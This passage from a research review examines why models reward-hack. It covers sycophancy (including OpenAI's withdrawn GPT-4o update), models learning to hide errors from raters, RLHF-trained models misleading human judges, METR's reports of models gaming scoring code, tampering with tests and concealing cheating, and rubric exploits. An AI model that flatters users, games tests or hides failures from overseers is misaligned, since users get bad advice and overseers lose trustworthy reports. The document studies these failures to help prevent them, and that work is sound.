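To detect hidden context, they train reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range reflects disagreement in the judgements, so it need not shrink as the data grows, unlike the disagreement within an ensemble. They tested this on hh-rlhf, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a standard reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored an unsafe answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

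The version that predicted a range made this mistake 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but 13.4% of the time when they used a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Using the low score works well when failing one of two objectives should be enough to reject an answer. It would not help the patients and doctors, because the mixture also has the best worst case.

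### Raters under strain

The same person may judge differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, may start to favour answers that validate the user immediately and postpone practical help. Earlier research on annotators mostly looked at lasting differences between people, such as how their beliefs affect which texts they label as toxic.

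Their calculations show how a modest effect could grow. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes these raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. If that answer would otherwise win half its comparisons, it wins 53%, which gives it a score advantage of 0.12. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving this answer instead of its rival rise by a factor of 3.3. A policy that would otherwise split evenly between only these two answers would give the validating one 77% of the time.

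Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this effect. Shared conditions can also make a large group of raters provide less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any raters. Most of the evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content, but only the companies have the records needed to test this.

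They have also planned a pilot study to measure the emotional style of answers to 200 prompts at three stages of Tülu 3's training. The pilot could show whether their measures of style are reliable, but not whether raters' condition caused any differences. If rested raters do judge differently, comparisons made under better conditions would correct the problem.

### When non-experts can stand in for experts

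A lawyer can spot a dangerous lease clause that most raters would miss, but lawyers' time is expensive. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which plentiful non-expert data reduces how much expert data a developer needs.

The non-experts don't have to be right, but their judgements have to separate the prompts that experts would treat differently. Consider the answers that a policy trained on each group's judgements would give. For any two prompts, the main condition is

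difference between expert answers ≤ L × difference between non-expert answers

where L is a constant. If the non-expert policy answers two prompts in the same way, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert policy must also answer them in the same way. A developer can then use the non-expert data to learn which prompts belong together, and needs experts only to learn the right answer for each group. For example, if non-expert judgements sort 10,000 questions about medicines into 20 groups, experts might need to answer 20 questions instead of 10,000, even if the non-experts had the wrong answer for every group.

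Zhu and colleagues add two conditions. The non-expert policy must produce every kind of answer the experts want, though perhaps for a different prompt. A small set of numbers must also be enough to describe how the answers vary from prompt to prompt.

The main condition can fail in the cases where sycophancy does the most harm. Suppose non-experts prefer that the restaurant investor get the same compliment whether her lease is sound or ruinous. A lawyer would want different answers, but the non-expert data puts the two leases in the same group, and collecting more of it will not separate them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so non-expert data may still help when they fail, but this result no longer guarantees that it will.

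### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

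The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

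Changes that pass tests separately can still cause problems together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but all three put it behind by 0.2, so optimisation starts to favour flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

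OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment. The company reports no comparison with the same update trained without the votes, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the sycophancy the votes caused.

If the data lacked anything important, it was probably later judgements, or judgements from people who do not usually vote. Missing prompts or answers are not a convincing explanation, because the votes came from users judging answers in ChatGPT itself, and the trial users had seen the new model's answers and still liked them. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy after only two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, so a somewhat longer or larger trial might have revealed it. But the company could also have found it without new preference data, by testing for sycophancy or giving more weight to its expert testers' doubts.

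### Do people rate flattery highly when it serves them badly?

The three experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured both how much people liked a reply and how it affected them. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person seeking advice to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares the averages for sycophantic replies with those for critical ones.

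| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of reply | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +15% | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +9% | +25% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but being told this did not significantly change the reply's effect on their judgement.

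A reward based on these ratings would favour the sycophantic replies. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on immediate user preferences can therefore amplify sycophancy, but they did not train a model to test this.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings do not show how often people would choose the sycophantic reply over the alternative. Someone who saw both might notice what the flattering reply had left out. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who saw a mistake next to an explained correction tended to choose the correction. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so a tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have been as popular as the flattery.

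The harm is clearest in the imagined conflicts, where other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody checked who was at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. All participants lived in the US. The outcomes were mostly intentions they reported straight after the exchange, so the experiments do not show how people's lives went afterwards.

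### A gap in coverage or the wrong target?

A defender of the data explanation could say that developers collected these ratings too early, and that the restaurant investor would favour a warning if they asked her again after her rent had doubled. On this view, the time of the judgement is another kind of hidden context. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction fits this reading.

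Follow-up data would be expensive to collect. Suppose 20% of people who receive candid advice regret following it, compared with 25% of those who receive flattering advice. A developer would need about 1,090 follow-up answers for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one user in ten replies, that means contacting about 10,900 people in each group. The result would be one average difference across all situations, whereas a reward model has to learn which advice works in which situation. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and other events since the conversation may have affected their answers.

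A developer might supplement a few follow-up answers with many immediate votes, treating the follow-up answers as expert data and the votes as non-expert data. Zhu and colleagues' main condition fails here too if people like the same compliment whether the lease is good or bad.

The opposing view is that satisfaction is the wrong target at any time. If a chatbot persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely her friend's fault, she may lose the friend and still be grateful for the advice, so asking her to rate it a month later would not correct the mistake. The advice also harms the friend, but nobody asks the friend to rate it. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, because people are short-sighted or lack information, and with the interests of others.

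Long-term measures can reward the behaviour developers want to prevent. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so a developer who used return visits as a sign of long-term value would reward flattery even more. A policy trained on later satisfaction can also raise its reward either by giving advice that turns out well or by convincing people that bad advice was good.

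People also may not have a single preference that better timing would reveal. PRISM's participants said in a survey which qualities they wanted in an AI model, and later said why they had chosen particular answers. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities and the reasons, although the task's design may partly explain this.

When users eventually notice a harm and can trace it back to the advice, the problem is missing preference data, and collecting their later judgements should reduce sycophancy. Missing data is a poor explanation for harms that users never notice or that fall on someone else. For those, developers need a different measure, such as whether a friendship survived the advice or what an independent adviser thinks of the answer.

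Researchers could find out how common each kind of harm is by repeating the live-chat experiment and contacting both sides of each conflict some months later.

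## What if the raters cannot see whether an answer is good?

In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved attempts in which the hand only appeared to hold the ball because it had moved in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this as an early example of feedback based on a false belief. The raters needed a second camera angle to see that the hand wasn't holding the ball. Neither their preferences nor missing coverage explains the mistake, because they wanted the right outcome and watched the faulty behaviour itself.

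A lack of time or skill can have the same effect. A rater who skims the restaurant investor's lease will miss the clause that lets the rent double, and may honestly prefer the answer "the terms look excellent". A hundred more raters who skim it will probably make the same choice.

### What raters infer from an incomplete view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what a model did, such as a log of the commands it ran on a computer. From the log, the rater forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible run. The rater then compares the runs by their average value under that belief:

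P(rater prefers run 1) = logistic(β × (believed value of run 1 − believed value of run 2))

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with believed value in place of true value. The constant β sets how consistently the rater picks the run that seems better. So if each run always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good each run looks and trains the policy to produce runs that look good.

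In their main example, a model has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5. The model can also add a command that hides error messages. Suppose that hiding a failure loses 1 more point and that the CUDA installation works half the time.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the model may have stopped after installing them, which scores 1 point, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, which scores −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the run at −2. If the model leaves the error visible, the rater can see that the run scores −4. The table follows from Lang and colleagues' formulas.

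| What the model does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last policy, although the second is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, and the trained policy also looks better to them. The term does not require the model to intend anything.

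Adding raters makes the error more likely. When β is 1, a single rater prefers a hidden failure to an open one 88% of the time, and a majority of five raters prefers it 99% of the time.

A more suspicious rater would avoid this mistake. With these numbers, hiding errors stops benefiting the policy once the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a failure occurred when the log is silent. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would be equal on average. But Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and suspicion has drawbacks too.

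Their second example shows this drawback. A model earns 1 point for installing Python. It may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work, which adds 5 points if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. The ordinary log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The model can switch on a detailed log, but a successful installation then produces a long report that the user dislikes reading, so the model loses, say, 1 point.

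Suppose the installation works half the time and the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success. Trying to install NumPy with the ordinary log is worth 3.0 on average, but the rater estimates its value at 0.75. Trying it with the detailed log is worth 2.5, and the rater estimates that correctly, so RLHF chooses the detailed log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the model gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

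Lang and colleagues assume that a given run always produces the same log. They prove that if RLHF picks a policy that is not truly best, and would not have picked the best one, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also applies to DPO. The proof assumes that raters calculate expected values, which real people do not do reliably, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

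### When no amount of feedback reveals the true reward

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF is designed as if the rater has seen everything. A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for this. In four small simulations with artificial raters, Lang and colleagues built the raters' beliefs into the training of the reward model. This led to the best policy in three simulations, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four.

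The correction can fail even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the model added the command to hide errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only their average value, which is 11. Values of 111 for success with the command and −89 for success without it fit the comparisons equally well. A policy trained on those values would hide errors every time.

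In general, the comparisons determine the value of every run, up to a constant that does not matter, only if every change to the rewards, other than one that just shifts this constant, would alter the rater's believed value for something they might see. The NumPy example meets this condition because the unambiguous logs show the value of Python alone, and the rest of the ambiguous log's value must come from NumPy.

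Real raters do not hold probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × worth)

rating = sum over features of (strength the rater believes × worth)

If a rater praises the robot because they believe it grasped the ball, a developer who knows this can attribute the praise to grasping rather than to moving in front of the ball. The approach also covers raters who see everything but can't assess it, such as someone who reads a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

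To use it, a developer has to know which features the rater cares about, how strongly each run has them, and what the rater believes after each observation. The rater's beliefs also have to vary enough. Suppose a rater assumes that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong. The developer can then infer from the ratings how much the rater values confidence and correctness together, but not how much the rater values either alone. To separate the two, the developer would need some answers that this rater believes are confident but wrong.

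No developer has a complete list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A belief model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, hoping that simple linear maps connect these to human concepts. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper is theoretical and does not test it on human feedback.

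Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The data would have no gaps, but to work out what the person wants, the developer would still have to decide which of the person's actions are mistakes.

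Suppose someone always chooses a compliment over a warning about a lease. The compliment may be worth 1 point more to them, or the warning may be worth 4 points more but they overrate the compliment by 5 because they wrongly believe the lease is safe. Both explanations predict the same choice, so predicting the person's behaviour more accurately won't show which is right and would only reproduce any mistake more faithfully. Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as the main part of the problem.

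He grants that simple assumptions about error have worked in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. His argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often raters' mistakes matter. Developers can also learn about mistakes by using more than the table of behaviour, for instance by giving more weight to a choice made after reading the lease than to one made before. To do this, they need an assumption about which judgements to trust, which they can't get by collecting more choices.

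In an online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations, including awkward borderline cases, might specify the concept in every respect that matters. The other replies that an AI system strongly optimised against human ratings would probably end up aiming at the rating process. More examples seem more likely to help with cases that people judge well, such as a picnic or a film with friends, than with those in which a bad outcome looks like a good one, because if raters make the same mistake throughout the data, the system would learn that mistake.

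### Does training on human feedback make errors harder to see?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether raters become easier to fool after a model is trained with RLHF. In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure raters' mistakes.

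For the questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one of two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten for each program. The table shows changes in percentage points, and its last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

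| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. After training on judgements of similar arguments, the readers did worse than chance.

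The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. One passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled raters much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than optimisation itself, caused the extra errors.

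Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found from the code that neither reward model for the questions received the passage. The policy received only the opening of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could hardly have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

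Chandna and colleagues then repeated that setting with full passages for both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. Even with the cut passages, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something else in the setup.

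The original researchers reply in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs is common in practice. The first point is partly reasonable, since most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, not three minutes. But a hurried reader can still search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. Their original paper also presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention that the reward model lacked the text.

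The raters in the human study did have the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers from these trained models. The critique undermines the further claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It covers only one of the three settings. It also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were. Chandna and colleagues found that the programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

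### Giving raters more to go on

One reply to the objection is that better-informed judges produce a better reward. The repeat experiment is also the best evidence here for this. It used a reward model fitted to general human preferences, and accuracy improved greatly once both the policy and the reward model had the text in question. But the judge given the extra information was a reward model, and human raters would benefit from a longer text only if they also had time to read it.

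Tools do not always help either. The programming students could run each program on inputs of their choice. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before the training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes in judging them. The training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests, so passing such tests was no longer good evidence that a program worked.

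AI systems could help raters by criticising an answer, arguing for the other side, writing harder tests, or breaking a task into parts that a person can check. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They tried one automatic detector, a probe of the model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than chance on their own model.

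Raters could also question the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that tampers with a camera so that everything looks fine, although the system's own predictions contain the information that the picture is false. If raters could get at that information, they would judge what happened instead of what the camera recorded. Lang and colleagues describe extracting it as an unsolved problem, partly because it requires translating the model's concepts into human ones. Training can also make the model's answers to raters' questions, like its other outputs, convincing instead of true.

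Checking only some of the work takes less effort, but a few informed judgements do not outweigh many uninformed ones. In the CUDA example, a rater who inspects the computer sees that a hidden failure is worth −5, and then prefers an open failure 73% of the time. If developers pool these comparisons with unchecked ones, they have to inspect about 62% of the hidden failures before most of the comparisons favour open failures.

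Developers could instead train only on comparisons that someone has checked, or on cases that people can judge reliably. This removes the bad labels, but it also makes the data sparser and less representative, with perhaps no examples of the hardest cases. The reward model then has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones.

### Is uninformed judgement a kind of missing data?

A defender of the data explanation might say that the dataset lacks the choices the same raters would have made if they had seen the full log. A simple experiment could test this by showing the raters the same pair of runs again, with nothing hidden, and counting how many change their minds. If most do, collecting judgements under better conditions would fix the reward.

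In that wide sense the explanation still holds, but without its main assumption, that people already judge answers well enough and the reward model fails only on answers they did not compare. The new dataset could have the same prompts, answers, raters and number of comparisons as the old one, and differ only in the quality of the judgements. Neither "sparse" nor "unrepresentative" describes what was wrong with the old data, unless defenders of the claim stretch "unrepresentative" to cover every mistaken label.

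The wide sense also assumes that someone can make an informed judgement. A lawyer can read the lease and an engineer can inspect the computer, but there are some faults that no rater can detect, however much time and help they have. For example, if no mathematician can follow a proof, more or better-chosen human comparisons would not show whether it is correct, though a program that checks each step might.

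## Why do models hack rewards that involve no human preferences?

Models also hack verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, which don't rely on human raters. Gaps in preference data therefore cannot explain reward hacking in general.

The organisation METR tests AI models on programming and AI research tasks and scores the results automatically. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers raised their scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or in the setup of the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and in over 30% of runs on another set called RE-Bench, including every run of one task. METR suggests that hacking was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, but those tasks may also have been harder.

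People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

By 2026, cheating could make a model's abilities hard to measure. That June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

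| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so a developer who trusted the automatic scores would probably have greatly overestimated the model. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

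METR evaluated the models after training, so these tests do not show how the models learned to cheat. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training itself. In that study, models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check on whether the answer used evidence from the image. The table gives the percentage of a trained 2-billion-parameter model's answers that a much larger model classed as reward hacking.

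| Reward | Clear prompts | Ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| Form, reference answer and image keywords | 27.7 | 36.7 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model and clear prompts, the first two rates fell to 18.3% and 11.9%. Under both rewards, hacking was even more common among answers that scored higher than the model's answers from before reinforcement learning, so training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

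The first reward was deliberately poor, so we can't use its hacking rates to estimate how often hacking happens elsewhere. Comparing the rewards is more useful. Ambiguous prompts made hacking more common under every reward, and Yao, Wang and colleagues warn that adding such prompts without improving the reward makes the problem worse. The main fault here was in how the reward scored answers, which a larger set of prompts would not correct.

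### When the criteria are written down

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric can directly state what people want, whereas a comparison records only which answer someone preferred.

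In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge may accept an answer that does not meet a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

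With the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

The strong judge did not make up for incomplete rubrics. The three models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

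A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. For example, if a rubric for the medicine leaflet gives one point for each of nine warnings and one for making no false claims, a summary with all nine warnings and several false claims scores 9 out of 10. That is two points more than a summary with six warnings and no errors.

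Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each training setup only once. The strong-judge model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, kept rising throughout training, which seems to conflict with the fall in quality. But HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to what an answer contains, so it may miss the same faults. A direct test would be to repeat the training with added criteria that penalise errors and padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the related approach of repairing defects in rubrics before training starts.

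Reward hacking depends on how training uses a rubric, as well as on which criteria the rubric lacks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the rubrics unchanged but removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. On a science benchmark, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked and then fell 21.5 points under ordinary training, compared with 16.4 points when training left out about half the criteria at each step. Each figure comes from a single run, but the method seems to have reduced hacking without adding any information about what people want.

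A biased judge can also cause hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reliably reproduced reward hacking by giving judges known biases. A judge's bias is the counterpart of rater bias in preference data.

Rubrics are a less clear counterexample than unit tests because the language models that apply them may have acquired some of their biases from human preference data.

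### Models that can say what the user wants

The data explanation has the most difficulty accounting for the fact that some models can recognise their own hacking as unwanted. After o3 produced a plan to hack one programming task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Missing information doesn't explain why o3 hacked this task, though it was a natural explanation for older systems that exploited faults in video games, because those systems had no general knowledge of what their designers intended.

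On another task, METR also tried adding each of four instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs per instruction. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. The margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points, so METR could have missed a modest effect, but clearer instructions did not stop o3 from planning to hack.

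Training can also teach a model to hack rewards despite explicit instructions not to. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with faulty checks. The prompt described the faults and told the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them in most of the settings tried.

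This does not prove that the models knowingly act against users' wishes. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its hacking did follow the user's intention. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are allowed. A model's later answer also may not reflect what caused its behaviour. In some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning but then submitted a hack. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating.

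A model can describe what people want and still be trained on a reward that doesn't reflect it. If the tests give a working program and a cheat the same score, training reinforces both. Suppose a model initially cheats in one of every 1,000 attempts, passing the tests earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and τ is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would cheat, according to the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

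| Honest attempts that pass before training | Cheating after training, if it starts at 1 in 1,000 | Cheating after training, if it starts at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 87% | 6% |

The model learns to cheat on the hard problem because almost all the attempts that pass are cheats. Teaching it beforehand that cheating is unwanted can make it cheat less at the start of training, and therefore less by the end. But a successful cheat still earns more reward than an honest failure.

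METR suggests that unrepresentative training data may still be part of the explanation. Its tasks probably resemble those used to train models to get high scores more than those used to train models to follow people's wishes. Training models to follow people's wishes may therefore involve too few long programming tasks. METR thinks that more varied examples might be enough to stop models exploiting automatic scores, which developers can test.

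However, METR also warns that penalising only detected hacks could teach models to hack in less obvious ways. It would prefer developers to use those hacks to repair the scoring program. More examples of good behaviour might make hacking rarer, but an unrepaired program would still reward it.

### Is an incomplete test a gap in coverage?

The data explanation can also apply to the tests themselves. A programmer who wants a function to sort any list might test it on five lists. Those five are a small sample of the lists it should sort, so a function that sorts only those five exploits a gap in coverage, much as the leaflet summariser exploited the lack of comparisons with very long summaries.

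This describes some hacks well. If a program fails on 10% of lists, it has a 59% chance of passing five randomly chosen tests but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50, so adding tests quickly catches ordinary mistakes. But if a model can see the tests, it can write a program that passes all of them and still fails on other lists. Hiding the tests prevents this only while they stay hidden, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating revealed test information that the task was supposed to conceal.

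More tests would not help if the model tampers with the scoring program so that it always reports a pass. One could still call this a gap in coverage, since the designer never checked how the scoring would respond to tampering. Fluri and colleagues' worst-case results similarly show that a reward can be accurate on its data and still badly misjudge something rare. But this use of "coverage" includes everything the designer failed to anticipate.

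| Weakness in the reward | Effect of adding more cases of the same kind | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover too few inputs | Less hacking, if the model cannot see the new tests | More varied, hidden tests |
| The judge accepts criteria that the answer does not meet | Little change, since the judge repeats its mistakes | A more accurate judge |
| The rubric leaves out errors and padding | Little change if new rubrics leave out the same things | Criteria for what an answer should avoid |
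| The model can alter the scoring | No change | Scoring that the model cannot reach |

Only the first row closely resembles sparse data. The second is closer to rater bias, the third resembles unrepresentative data, with criteria in place of comparisons, and the fourth is a security problem.

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis, from the survey by Wang and colleagues, is just as broad, so it would not help a developer decide whether to collect comparisons, write more tests, replace the judge or protect the scoring program. It also covers cases that adding questions would not solve. If a developer wants a valid proof but checks only the final answer, a made-up argument that ends in the right answer will pass on every question.

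Extending the data explanation to tests and rubrics therefore supports only the narrower claim that many hacks exploit cases the designers did not sample, not the claim that gaps in preference data cause reward hacking in general. Once the explanation also has to cover biased judges and insecure scoring, it amounts to little more than the claim that proxies are imperfect.

### How far does learned hacking spread?

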